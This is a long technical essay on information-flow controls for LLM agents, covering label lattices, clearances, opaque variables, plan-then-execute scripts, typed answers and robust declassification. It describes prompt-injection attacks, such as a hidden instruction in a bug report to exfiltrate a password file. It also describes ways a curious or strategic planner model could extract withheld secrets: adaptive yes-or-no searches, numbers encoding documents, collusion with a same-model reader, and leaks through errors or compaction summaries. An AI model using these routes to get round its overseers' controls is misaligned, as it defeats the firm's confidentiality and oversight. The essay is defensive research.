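The rules disagree on two of the four sources, and the integrity rule admits the manual, which is the document the designers most want to keep out. The manual is correctly labeled "trusted" because it is accurate, but its accuracy is also the reason to withhold it.

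If the program applied both rules before tool results entered the context, only results from the database would get through, and the assistant could no longer find out who sells a part. The program should instead check secrecy before a result enters the context and integrity before a tool call runs. The assistant can then read suppliers' pages, but the program refuses consequential tool calls afterwards. If one of those pages contains a hidden instruction to look up the approval procedure, the assistant may obey it, but the program will still withhold the manual.

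Real systems use the same pattern of labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of the server that connects agents to GitHub, where programmers store code. The server labels files from private repositories "private" and "trusted", like the manual, and files from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", like the suppliers' pages. A defense that hid only untrusted data would hide code that anyone can read on the web while showing the model any private code it asked for.

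In another of Microsoft's examples, the reader sets leave out the agent, which acts for its user, Alex, and reads whatever Alex may read. Alex asks the agent to deal with unanswered e-mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent reads both messages, its reply carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the reply cannot go to Marco without Alex's approval.

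To limit what an agent learns, designers have to treat it as a separate reader with fewer permissions than the person using it. Sandhu's account of military systems includes a similar arrangement. A user with top-secret clearance can log in at the secret level, and programs in that session can then read nothing higher. Similarly, the finance director could ask the engineering assistant about gaskets without giving it access to everything the director may read.

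### Checks that come after the model has read the data

When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they created hidden variables only for results with low integrity and relied on policies at tool calls for secrecy. Their general hiding rule compares whole labels, so it could also hide secret data, but they had little reason to use it that way because their benchmark was about prompt injection.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials).

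The walkthrough in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows an agent that handles bug reports. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a comment. The agent reads the report and may be fooled into opening the file. The program allows the call, labels the contents "trusted" and "private", and adds them to the model's context. The program blocks the agent only when it tries to post the comment, because the posting tool accepts nothing above "public". This prevents the theft, but the model has already read the file.

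The framework has one setting that keeps data from the main model. It is on by default and replaces untrusted results with references to hidden variables. The malicious report then stays out of the model's context unless the model requests it, but the password file still enters as plain text because it is trusted. Microsoft's documentation lists no equivalent option for private data.

A designer could try to get the same effect with the settings that exist:

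- Tools can have a cap on confidentiality. But the program compares the cap with the context that the request came from. If the designer puts a "public" cap on the tool that opens the manual, an assistant with a public context can call it, and the private text comes back.
- The designer could deliberately mislabel the manual as untrusted, so that the program hides it. The model could then call the tool that reveals hidden variables, which the framework always permits, with a log entry. That may be enough for a cooperative model, but a curious one would probably look.

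The defaults have the same bias. According to the documentation, an unlabeled tool result counts as untrusted and public (the announcement says "trusted" and public), and Microsoft describes this as failing closed. That is correct for integrity, where "untrusted" is the strict label, but not for secrecy, where "public" is the loosest. An odd consequence is that, with the documented defaults, the program would hide an unlabeled manual from the model and show it a correctly labeled one.

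Some policies relax the secrecy check when the context is trusted. In Microsoft's example of a tool that posts messages to a chat channel, the program sends the message even when some members of the channel are not permitted readers, as long as no untrusted text has entered the context. Costa and colleagues explain the reasoning, called robust declassification. Declassification is a deliberate exception that lowers the secrecy of data, and if no outsider has influenced the model, the program can assume that the disclosure was intended. But this inference depends on the model being cooperative. A purchasing assistant that had read only the manual would have a completely trusted context, so the policy would let it post the signing limit to a channel that the engineering assistant reads.

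None of the release's rules keeps private data from the main model. Adding such a rule would take little code, because the framework already checks the labels on every tool result before the model sees it. Microsoft lists hiding confidential data from the planner as a future direction.

### A ceiling on what a process may read

In Bell-LaPadula, a program runs at a fixed level, which is the highest level it may read and the lowest it may write. Most agent systems instead use a floating label, which starts low and rises as the program reads. This label still limits writing, since a program that has read something secret can no longer write to public places. But because it rises to match whatever the program reads, limiting reading requires a separate label, the clearance, which is a fixed upper limit on the labels of the data a program may read.

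LIO, a Haskell library, supports labels for both trust and secrecy. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use it for AI agents in *Language-Based Agent Control*. Their agent acts by writing small programs, and the system runs a program only if its types are correct. While the program runs, LIO keeps a current label that summarizes everything the program has read. In one example, a program fetches data from an untrustworthy website and then tries to write to the user. The fetch succeeds but lowers the program's integrity, so LIO raises an error at the write.

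Zhou and colleagues also tested this approach under severe conditions, altering their system so that whenever an agent read text containing an attack, the attacker's text completely replaced the agent's instructions. All four models they tested resisted all 735 attacks with the policies on, and between 425 and 621 with them off, depending on the model. The policies also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, from between 494 and 558 of the 735 to between 294 and 351. Because the test doesn't rely on the model behaving well, it is closer to Harry's text editor than most injection benchmarks are. It still measures only what the agents did, not what they learned. Zhou and colleagues list clearance among LIO's features, but their policy for agents reduces an agent's privileges after it has read untrusted data.

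A clearance for the engineering assistant would work like this. Let ℓ be the label of the context so far and *c* the clearance. The program admits a tool result labeled *r* only if

ℓ ⊔ r ⊑ c

The context's label ℓ starts at the bottom of the lattice, and each admitted result leaves it at or below the clearance *c*. Since ℓ ⊑ c always holds, the second property of the join reduces the test to r ⊑ c, so the program can check each result's label r without considering earlier results. No result labeled above *c* can enter the context, regardless of what the model requests or why.

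Both rules in the table of four sources have this form. The integrity rule sets *c* to (trusted, restricted), and the secrecy rule sets it to (untrusted, open). A program that already enforces the integrity rule would need only one label changed to enforce the secrecy rule.

FIDES hides a result if its label is stricter than the context's current label. This rule resembles a clearance, except that the current label rises when the planner uses a tool to inspect a hidden value. Once the planner has inspected one restricted page of the manual, the program will show it other restricted results in plain text. This makes sense for injection, because a context that is already untrusted has little left to protect. When the goal is secrecy, later results may still need hiding, because a model that has learned the signing limit may not know which account the money comes from.

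A clearance works only if the labels are correct. FIDES labels all tool descriptions (trusted, public), so a clearance would admit the one that names the finance director.

A fixed clearance also cannot prevent a model from combining facts it is allowed to know separately. If r₁ ⊑ c and r₂ ⊑ c, then r₁ ⊔ r₂ ⊑ c, so two admissible results are always admissible together. For example, a supplier's page might show that the firm pays small invoices within two days, and the materials database might record who ordered each part. Neither reveals much alone, but together they suggest whose name to put on a small invoice.

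Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall policy, which consulting firms use to solve a similar problem with people. A new consultant may read about any client. After reading one bank's confidential information, the consultant loses access to every other bank's, but can still read about an oil company. This applies even to a consultant who has done nothing wrong, because knowing both banks' affairs is itself a conflict of interest. The engineering firm could similarly stop an assistant that has seen who orders parts from opening pages about payment terms. The program would have to record which kinds of information each assistant has read and lower that assistant's clearance accordingly.

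## Hiding results from the planner and fixing the plan in advance

A clearance keeps a restricted result out of the model's context, but then the model can't use the result at all. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to send an order for gaskets to whoever has to approve it. The approver's name is in the manual that the designers want to withhold, but the assistant only needs to pass that name to the mail tool, which it can do without reading the name.

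### A name in place of a value

An opaque variable is a name that the planner can pass between tools without seeing the value it stands for. Costa and colleagues describe a planner that receives every tool result in this form. It would handle the gasket order as follows:

1. The planner requests a tool that looks up the approver for an order.
2. The program runs the tool, stores the approver's address in its own memory and makes up a new name for it, say #lookup_0.
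3. The program adds only "#lookup_0" to the planner's context.
4. The planner requests the mail tool, with #lookup_0 as the recipient and the order as the message.
5. The program replaces #lookup_0 with the stored address and runs the mail tool.
6. The planner tells the engineer that the order has gone to the approver.

The order reaches the right person, but the model never receives that person's name or address. The program can also restrict the model's output so that it can only refer to variables that exist.

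In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement as a defense against prompt injection. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the planner and a reader. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the e-mail, store it as $VAR1 and have the reader summarize $VAR1. The controller gives the reader the actual text, stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then outputs "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary on the user's screen. The planner organizes the whole task without reading the e-mail or the summary.

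Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets text through to the planner wastes the effort.

FIDES hides less, because it stores a result and its label under a name only if that label is stricter than the context's. Otherwise, if the result is a list or a record, FIDES repeats the test on each part. It leaves anything whose label is not stricter in plain text. The context's label stays the same, so the planner is still allowed to call other tools.

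This test could be applied to secrecy by using the assistant's fixed clearance in place of the context's current label. It could then hide some fields of a record and show others. The planner would see an order's part number and price, but only a placeholder name for the field that says who approved it. In the e-mail about the failed weld test, the signing limit is one sentence in a paragraph, so the test could hide it without hiding the rest only if somebody had given that sentence its own label.

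### Writing the whole plan before reading anything

Willison's planner makes its requests one at a time, whereas the planner in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, writes them all at the start as a script. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder, where Bob's address is somewhere in the last e-mail. The planner sees only this request and writes a few lines in a restricted form of Python that fetch the e-mail, have a reader extract the address, and send a fixed message to whatever address the reader finds. A special interpreter then runs the script, tracks which values came from which others, and checks each tool call against a policy.

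CaMeL is meant to fix a weakness in the two-model pattern. An attacker's e-mail can fool the reader into returning the attacker's address, and a planner that sees only a variable name would send the message there. CaMeL can stop this because its interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted e-mail. The weakness matters much less when the aim is to limit what a model learns, because the planner doesn't learn either address.

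A script can also contain branches. For the gasket order, the planner could write this:

```
order = get_order("gaskets")
send_email(to=find_approver(order), body=order)
if needs_second_signature(order):
    send_email(to=find_second_approver(order), body=order)
```

The interpreter decides whether to send the second message. The planner has provided for both cases and doesn't need to find out which of them occurred. (It might still work this out later from the effects, as it might from an error.)

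Fixing an agent's plan in advance doesn't stop it from learning from the results unless they are also hidden from it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarizes six designs proposed by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and nothing it reads later can change them. But the results still go back to the agent. If the plan is to open a manual and then send an e-mail, an instruction hidden in the manual can't add a third step, but the agent still reads the manual. In a stricter design, the action selector, the agent can trigger tools but receives nothing back, so it learns nothing from them. This also limits the agent to little more than choosing from a fixed set of actions.

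Fixing the plan in advance would generally stop the attack in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, according to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In those 97, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan written for the user's task, so it would generally fail even without label checks. This protection depends on writing the plan first, so an agent that wrote the same plan and then read every file in the bank would resist those attacks just as well.

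### Why the planner also learns nothing

These barriers were designed to keep hostile instructions away from the planner. An instruction or a fact can influence the planner only if it enters the context. The program that replaces a text with a name keeps out both, because it doesn't check whether the text contains an order to forward e-mail or the amount below which nobody reviews a purchase.

CaMeL's designers did notice one benefit of this kind. Willison reports that the company hosting the planner never sees the tool results, so a user could run the planner in the cloud and a smaller reader at home, keeping private data on the home machine. The designers were thinking about the company's access to the data, but this setup also keeps the data from the planner itself.

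A short argument makes this exact. It uses a definition from Costa and colleagues. A task *t* consists of a user's request, a list of tools, and a set *D* of states that the stored data might be in. For each state *d*, let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, counting tool calls and the final reply but leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if some sequence solves it in every state:

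⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all d in D

Sending the order to its approver is data-independent if a tool call can refer to a stored value by name, because the same two calls work whoever the approver is. Doing today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent because different lists require different calls.

Now suppose two firms each use a planner that receives only names and cannot open what they refer to. The firms differ only in what their manuals say. Both planners get the same request, and the model makes the same random choices in both cases.

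1. Both contexts start out the same, with the same standing instructions, tool descriptions and request.
2. As long as the contexts match, the model produces the same output in both firms.
3. If that output is a tool call, the tools may return different results, but the program adds the same new name to both contexts, so they still match.

Repeating the last two steps shows that the contexts match until the final reply. The planner's context is the same whatever the data contains, so the planner can't learn anything about the data from it. If the random choices differ, the contexts may differ too, but each possible context has the same probability in both firms. The argument holds whether the model is cooperative, curious or strategic.

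The argument also shows that such a planner can only be sure of completing data-independent tasks, which are those where one sequence of tool calls works in every state. This is because identical contexts lead to identical tool calls. However, a planner that has a tool for opening variables and uses it may still learn a lot while doing a data-independent task.

Step 3 requires that the program hide the whole result and choose the name without regard to the contents. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested hid each field separately and left the structure of lists visible. In one of their transcripts, a user asked the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The program hid the channels' names and every message, but the planner could still count the messages. One channel returned an empty list, and the planner added Alice to it. In a banking task, the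 planner had to find the price of a New Year's gift. The program hid the payments' descriptions but not their dates, and the planner correctly guessed that the gift was the one payment dated January 1.

For the engineering firm, a list of three hidden approvers would reveal that the order needs three signatures, so the program should store the list under a single name.

### How a hidden value gets back into the context

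The simplest way to show the planner a hidden result is a tool that opens variables. FIDES has one because some tasks are impossible without it. When the planner calls the tool, the program replaces the variable's name in the conversation history with its value. This raises the context's label, which can block later tool calls, but the planner has already read the value. Costa and colleagues let the planner decide when to open a variable, and a planner working on a stuck order might open one to get more information. To limit what the planner learns, the program has to check the value's label against the clearance before opening the variable.

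A failed plan can also leak information to the planner. If CaMeL's script crashes, a loop outside the interpreter sends the error message to the planner, which writes a new script. An error such as "order 418 exceeds the limit of 5,000 for a single signature" would show the planner the information hidden in the variable. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the problem, but without a formal guarantee.

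The final reply can reveal hidden results to the planner on the next turn. In Willison's example, the controller shows the user the summary in place of $VAR2. If the program saves the conversation as the user saw it, the planner will read the summary when the user's next request arrives with that history. The program can avoid this by keeping the variable's name in the history and filling in the value only on the screen, but it can't stop the user from repeating what the screen showed. An engineer who asks "Why does Maria have to sign for gaskets?" has told the planner who signs. Willison warns that the design assumes the user's messages are safe, and that it fails if someone persuades a user to paste in hostile text. A user can also reveal a fact without being persuaded, by asking an ordinary follow-up question.

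### Summaries and memory

When a long conversation fills a model's context, the surrounding program has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The program inserted the summary as a message from the user every time.

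FIDES normally labels a user's message (trusted, public), its least restrictive label. A program that assigns labels by position would give the same label to a summary placed in a user message, whatever the model had read before writing it, so the summary would pass any clearance check.

Summaries also tend to keep details that a firm would want to withhold. Claude Code's compaction prompts include an instruction to preserve names, numbers and dates exactly. Fei and colleagues planted attackers' account numbers in data that an agent read during banking tasks, and under Claude Code's default prompt the number survived in 26 of 40 summaries. Lengthening the session with harmless tool calls did not make the number less likely to survive. The account numbers were not barred facts, but the instruction would apply to a signing limit in much the same way.

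Compaction can break the barrier if the summarizing model receives the program's full log, with the values filled in, because it can then copy the approver's address into the summary as plain text. If it receives only the planner's context, it sees #lookup_0 in place of the address and can only write that.

Memory works similarly over a longer period. Fei and colleagues note that an agent may be able to edit a project's instruction file, which the program loads as a user message in the next session. If a reader with access to the manual can write to such a file, the planner may receive the file's contents a week later without a variable hiding them.

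Their remedy protects only authorization. They keep an authenticated copy of what the user typed and derive the agent's permissions from that copy, while the agent continues to read the summary. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 test runs with this remedy, but the agent still learned whatever the summary contained. To limit what the agent learns, the program would have to label each summary with the join of the labels on everything the summarizing model read, then check that label against the clearance as it does for any other result.

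### What the tool list gives away

The planner learns some things before it calls any tool, because the program sends it the tool descriptions with every query. The comparison of the two firms assumed that both had the same descriptions. Real firms have different tools, which reflect how each firm works.

For example, the planner could write the line about second signatures in the gasket order script only because the tool list contained needs_second_signature and find_second_approver. From those names it learned that some orders need two signatures, but not which ones. A parameter called "audit_exempt" would reveal that some purchases are exempt from the audit.

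Variable names can have the same effect. FIDES builds them from the tool and field names so that the planner can tell what each variable contains. A variable called #read_manual_0.single_signature_limit reveals that a single-signature limit exists. If a tool returned a table with one entry per approver, labeled with the approver's name, the variable names would include the approvers' names even though the program hid the contents of the entries.

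Designers of injection defenses often have good reason to tell the planner more about the security rules. Garby and colleagues give their agent a list of tools with each tool's security requirements. Costa and colleagues suggest that planners given the labels and policies would more easily choose plans that the program will allow. The same information would also help a planner get around the firm's controls, if it were trying to.

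The firm could replace the script's three tools for finding approvers and checking signatures with one tool, submit_order, described only as submitting an order. The signature rules would be in the tool's code, which the planner never sees. The planner would lose some flexibility, but it has little legitimate need to choose between approvers.

### What hiding costs

Costa and colleagues tested three planners on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, which newer models replaced long ago. The basic planner reads every result. The variable-passing planner gets variable names in place of untrusted data and can't read the data itself. FIDES works the same way but can also ask a reader questions and open variables. The table gives the share of tasks that depend on data, then the share each planner completed when there was no attack.

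| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that depend on data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Basic planner | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Variable-passing planner | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The variable-passing planner comes closest to an assistant that can't learn what its tools return, and on average it completed 37.8 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner. Many of the tasks it failed are not data-dependent under the definition. In 47.5% of workspace tasks and 90% of travel tasks, the sequence of tool calls is fixed but some model has to read the text, for example to summarize it, and this planner had no model it could call to do that.

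Even so, its scores are probably too high. The planner completed 43.0% of the travel tasks, although the paper classifies none of them as doable by passing variables alone. Costa and colleagues attribute such successes to lucky guesses, tasks where the right answer is to do nothing, and gaps in the benchmark's scoring. When they used o1, a stronger reasoning model, the variable-passing planner completed only 2.0% of travel tasks. Its instructions were to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 may have followed them more often.

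Without policy checks, FIDES trailed the basic planner by an average of 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 with o1, the better model. Some of its performance comes from opening variables, so these scores don't measure what an assistant could do without learning anything.

Using scripts may reduce the number of tasks that fail when results are hidden from the planner. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and without policy checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs, or 66.7%. Only 56.2% of the banking tasks are data-independent, so scripts with branches may be handling some of the others, but the margin of error is over 20 points, which makes this weak evidence. With the policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs. The additional failures come from restrictions on what the script may do with untrusted data, and a designer who only wanted to limit the planner's knowledge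 might not need all of those restrictions.

The security results are more impressive. Attackers succeeded 152 times against the basic planner without policy checks, but never against any of the three planners with the checks on. Even with the checks, though, the basic planner still reads every e-mail and file in full, and the program only stops it from acting afterwards. The variable-passing planner saw none of the hidden text, and no injections succeeded against it even without the checks. AgentDojo scores completed tasks and successful attacks, so both planners have an attack count of zero, which doesn't show the difference in what they read.

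### Tasks that need a new plan

An obvious objection is that useful agents have to change their plans. Suppliers run out of stock, files are missing, and a planner that receives only variable names can't detect these problems. The figures for banking and Slack support this objection, since more than two-fifths of those tasks depend on data.

But the barrier doesn't have to cover the whole task. Most of the engineering assistant's replanning will concern information it is allowed to see. It can read on a supplier's page that a gasket is sold out and look for another seller, or learn from the materials database that an alloy corrodes in seawater and choose a different one. Only the approver's identity and the rules about signatures need to stay hidden behind names, and the planner can treat that part as fixed while it revises the rest.

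Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, that makes this kind of partial isolation easy to write. Its *fork* command copies the conversation for a single step and then discards the copy, and its *clear* command empties the conversation. A programmer can combine them to have a model read a restricted document in a temporary conversation and return one labeled value, which the program can keep out of the main conversation. This protects only the main planner, because the temporary instance still reads the document.

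The Randori agent lets its planner learn from mistakes without seeing real data. The planner writes a script and tests it on invented accounts and transactions, where reading any file returns the same placeholder sentence. If the script fails, the planner sees the error and tries again. Once a script works, the planner writes a final version, and only that version runs on the real data. With GPT-5.2 and all label checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL. Part of the difference arises because Randori's scripts can mark some untrusted data as trusted, but the result still shows that a planner can do its trial and error before any real data is involved.

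An engineering firm that used this method would have to invent its practice data. If somebody filled the practice manual with the real signing limits to save time, the first error message could reveal one of them to the planner. The final script could also fail on the real data in a way that practice didn't catch. The program would then have to stop or pass the job to a person, because sending the error to the planner would risk revealing real data.

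Some requests can't be handled this way. An engineer may ask why an order has been stuck for a week, and the answer may be a rule in the manual. A tool could show the engineer the relevant page without showing it to the planner, which is enough if the engineer can take over. If the assistant has to decide what to do next, it needs to learn something about why the order is stuck, and the designers have to decide how little they can tell it.

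## Short typed answers and how much they add up to

If a planner needs information about a stuck order before it can continue, the least the program can give it is a yes or no. In several existing defenses against prompt injection, the reader reads the hidden text and the planner sees only a typed answer, which is a reply restricted to a fixed form such as yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. These answers can still convey facts, so a designer who wants to limit what the planner learns has to work out how much information they can carry.

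### Three designs

In FIDES, the planner chooses the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to check three e-mails for a request to meet, and to create a calendar event if there is one:

1. The planner fetches the e-mails, and the program stores them under a name.
2. The planner asks the reader whether the e-mails contain a request to meet, and specifies a yes-or-no answer.
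3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the date, time and participants into a new variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

The program can enforce the form through constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any output that doesn't fit a given format. FIDES then adds the form to the answer's label, and orders the forms by how much information they can carry:

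yes or no ⊑ one item from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can use this part of the label. For example, it could allow a consequential action after the planner receives a yes or no drawn from an outsider's e-mail, because that answer gives the outsider at most one bit of influence, but block the action if the planner has received free text. Costa and colleagues tested a version without constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their scores don't measure how well typed answers work.

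Jacob and colleagues have the designer fix the form in advance. Their reader can also combine the permitted numbers, yes-or-no answers and list items into short lists or records. They built three agents:

- The shopping agent needs customer reviews to judge a product, but anyone can hide an instruction in a review. The reader turns each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner works from the medians and the number of reviews.
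- The calendar agent's reader turns e-mails into a list of time slots.
- The bug-fixing agent's reader turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) keeps free text but limits its length. It pairs a planner with a reader that follows the planner's work. At each step, the reader may pass on a hint of up to 100 characters (200 on AgentDojo), or nothing. Because the reader can see what the planner has seen and done, it can supply only what the planner lacks for its next action instead of summarizing the hidden text. Hu and colleagues assume that attackers need long messages to hijack a current model. They also tell the planner to treat hints as background information, and they use a separate model to screen each hint for injections.

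| Design | Test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| | Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
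| | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| | Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| | Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Typed answers did not reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, but they reduced it by 23 percentage points in bug fixing, where Jacob and colleagues think the wording of the bug reports matters. Twin Agent's performance did not fall on a similar set of bugs, although the two sets differ too much for a direct comparison. When Hu and colleagues blocked all communication from the reader to the planner, the planner fixed none of the bugs, so the reader's hints evidently provided most of the information it needed.

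Hu and colleagues also attacked their own system. They optimized short hints to persuade the planner to delete a file or add a secret code to one, then put a note in the bug report telling the reader to copy one of these hints word for word. In single-step tests, the reader copied it every time. Over whole tasks, the planner carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%), and when they reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded. Twin Agent appears to resist injection well, but it has no formal guarantee.

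For a designer who wants to limit what a model knows, the copying is more worrying than the 11 failures. One hint was that a file was missing the string "W8GD2M", and that string reached the planner intact. A signing limit would presumably reach the planner just as easily, since it would look harmless to a model that screens for instructions.

### What fits in an answer

An integer can't express an instruction, but an integer with no upper limit can encode any document. For example, replacing each character in the approvals manual with a three-digit code turns the whole manual into one very long number. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks, so they recognized that a series of harmless values can spell something out. Their general definition of an integer doesn't limit its size, although some fields, like the review scores, have a fixed range.

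A cooperative planner has no reason to decode a strange number, but a strategic planner might, especially if the reader is a copy of the same model and can settle on the same code.

An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, on average. This gives a ceiling for each form:

| Form of the answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three plans | 3 | 1.6 bits |
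| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 6.9 bits |
| A 64-bit integer | 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits |
| 100 characters from an English keyboard | 95¹⁰⁰ | about 657 bits |
| An integer of any size | Unlimited | No limit |

The second row comes from the bug-fixing agent, where a model that has read the bug report picks the best of three repair plans and returns only the plan's number.

The shopping agent's 6.9 bits are per review, so 20 reviews could carry 138 bits. Ordinary code could reduce this by calculating the medians and passing only those to the planner. The median of whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take only 21 values (0, 0.5, 1 and so on), so two medians carry at most 8.8 bits, however many reviews there are. Giving the planner the number of reviews as well would add a little more.

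Capping the size of an answer keeps out documents much better than it keeps out facts. A signing limit of 5,000 fits in 13 bits and needs no code, because it is already a number. A hint can hold a good deal more. This one covers all four subjects that the engineering firm wants to withhold, in 80 characters:

```
Under 5,000 one signature; Maria signs; account 7731-04; auditors come 12 March.
```

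### Twenty questions

Even one-bit answers can reveal an exact value if the planner gets enough of them. Suppose the signing limit is a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, and the planner may ask yes-or-no questions about it. It first asks whether the limit is at least 524,288, which rules out half the range, and each later question can halve what is left. After *k* answers the planner can tell 2ᵏ values apart. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, it can always find the exact limit with 20 questions.

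A real planner would probably need far fewer questions, because firms tend to choose round numbers. If only eight limits are plausible, three questions are enough.

Wrong answers slow the search without stopping it. If the reader is wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, each answer carries about half a bit:

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

The planner then needs at least about 20 / 0.53 ≈ 38 answers to find the limit reliably. A designer could add errors on purpose, but even making a quarter of the answers wrong raises the minimum only to about 106, and the assistant would also get wrong answers to a quarter of its legitimate questions.

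The labels in FIDES don't register this accumulation. The join of a label with itself is the same label:

yes or no ⊔ yes or no = yes or no

A context with 20 yes-or-no answers about the manual therefore has the same label as a context with one. This is true of any lattice, so a designer who wants to count answers has to do it separately.

Leaving the total number of answers unlimited matters much less for prompt injection. An attacker who controls 20 yes-or-no answers can influence 20 of the planner's choices, some of which may be bad for the user. But the planner decides what each answer means, and a cooperative planner doesn't assemble the answers into a message, so limiting each answer to one bit bounds what an injection can do at that step. A planner that is searching for the signing limit does assemble the answers, so the designer has to limit their total number to bound what it learns.

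### Who chooses the question

The search works because the planner picks each question based on the last answer. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe a similar problem with a policy that lets a system reveal up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can choose them asks for four different ones each time and gets all 16 digits of a typical card in four purchases.

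In FIDES, the planner writes both the question and the form of the answer. In Twin Agent, the planner cannot ask directly, but the reader sees the planner's written reasoning and tries to supply what is missing. The planner could therefore probably get a name by writing that it needs to know who signs. Only Jacob and colleagues have the designer decide what the reader reports.

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition that covers this problem. Declassification is robust if an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the condition with a short program, in which *z* is secret and everyone can see *y*:

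```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can change *z*, perhaps by copying another secret into it, controls what the program releases. If the attacker can change neither, the declassification is robust.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give an even shorter example of a program that fails the condition. It computes *p* = *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret, *p* is public, and *u* is a number that starts at zero but that the attacker can change. Someone who only watches sees zero and learns nothing. An attacker who sets *u* to 1 reads the secret. Kanniwadi and Myers define robustness as follows. For every attacker *A* there must be a passive attacker *A*′, who can read public data but changes nothing, such that

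⟦program | A⟧ ≈ ⟦program | A′⟧

The brackets stand for the system's trusted outputs together with whatever the attacker is able to leak.

The same test applies to a yes-or-no question about the signing limit:

```
answer := declassify(signing_limit > amount)
```

If the planner chooses the amount, 14 questions are enough to find any whole-number limit up to 10,000. Now suppose that the program asks the question once per order, that the amounts are the totals of orders that engineers have placed, and that the planner has no influence over them. The planner is then a passive attacker. After 20 orders with totals spread at random between 0 and 10,000, it would on average have narrowed a limit of 5,000 to a range about 950 wide. It still learns something from every order, but much more slowly than if it could choose the amounts. (An assistant that recommends parts has some influence over what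 orders cost, so a real one would fall somewhere in between.)

### When the planner is the suspect

Robustness is always relative to a particular attacker. The designer describes that attacker's power with integrity labels, which mark anything the attacker can influence as untrusted. In FIDES, the attacker is an outsider.

FIDES treats a release from a trusted context as intentional. This rule fails when the planner itself is untrusted, because the planner chooses the question, the form of the answer and when to ask. All three are then untrusted, even if every document in the context came from the firm. Kanniwadi and Myers make the general point that a defense is correct only under the threat model it was designed for.

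To make declassification robust against the planner, the program would have to label the planner's output as untrusted from the start. Then no question the planner wrote could trigger a release. The reader could still answer questions the designers had written, using inputs the planner doesn't control, at times the planner doesn't choose.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is too strict for many useful systems. A password checker, for example, must report whether an untrusted person's guess was right, so the guess affects what the checker reveals. Programmers handle this with an endorsement, a deliberate exception that treats the guess as trusted.

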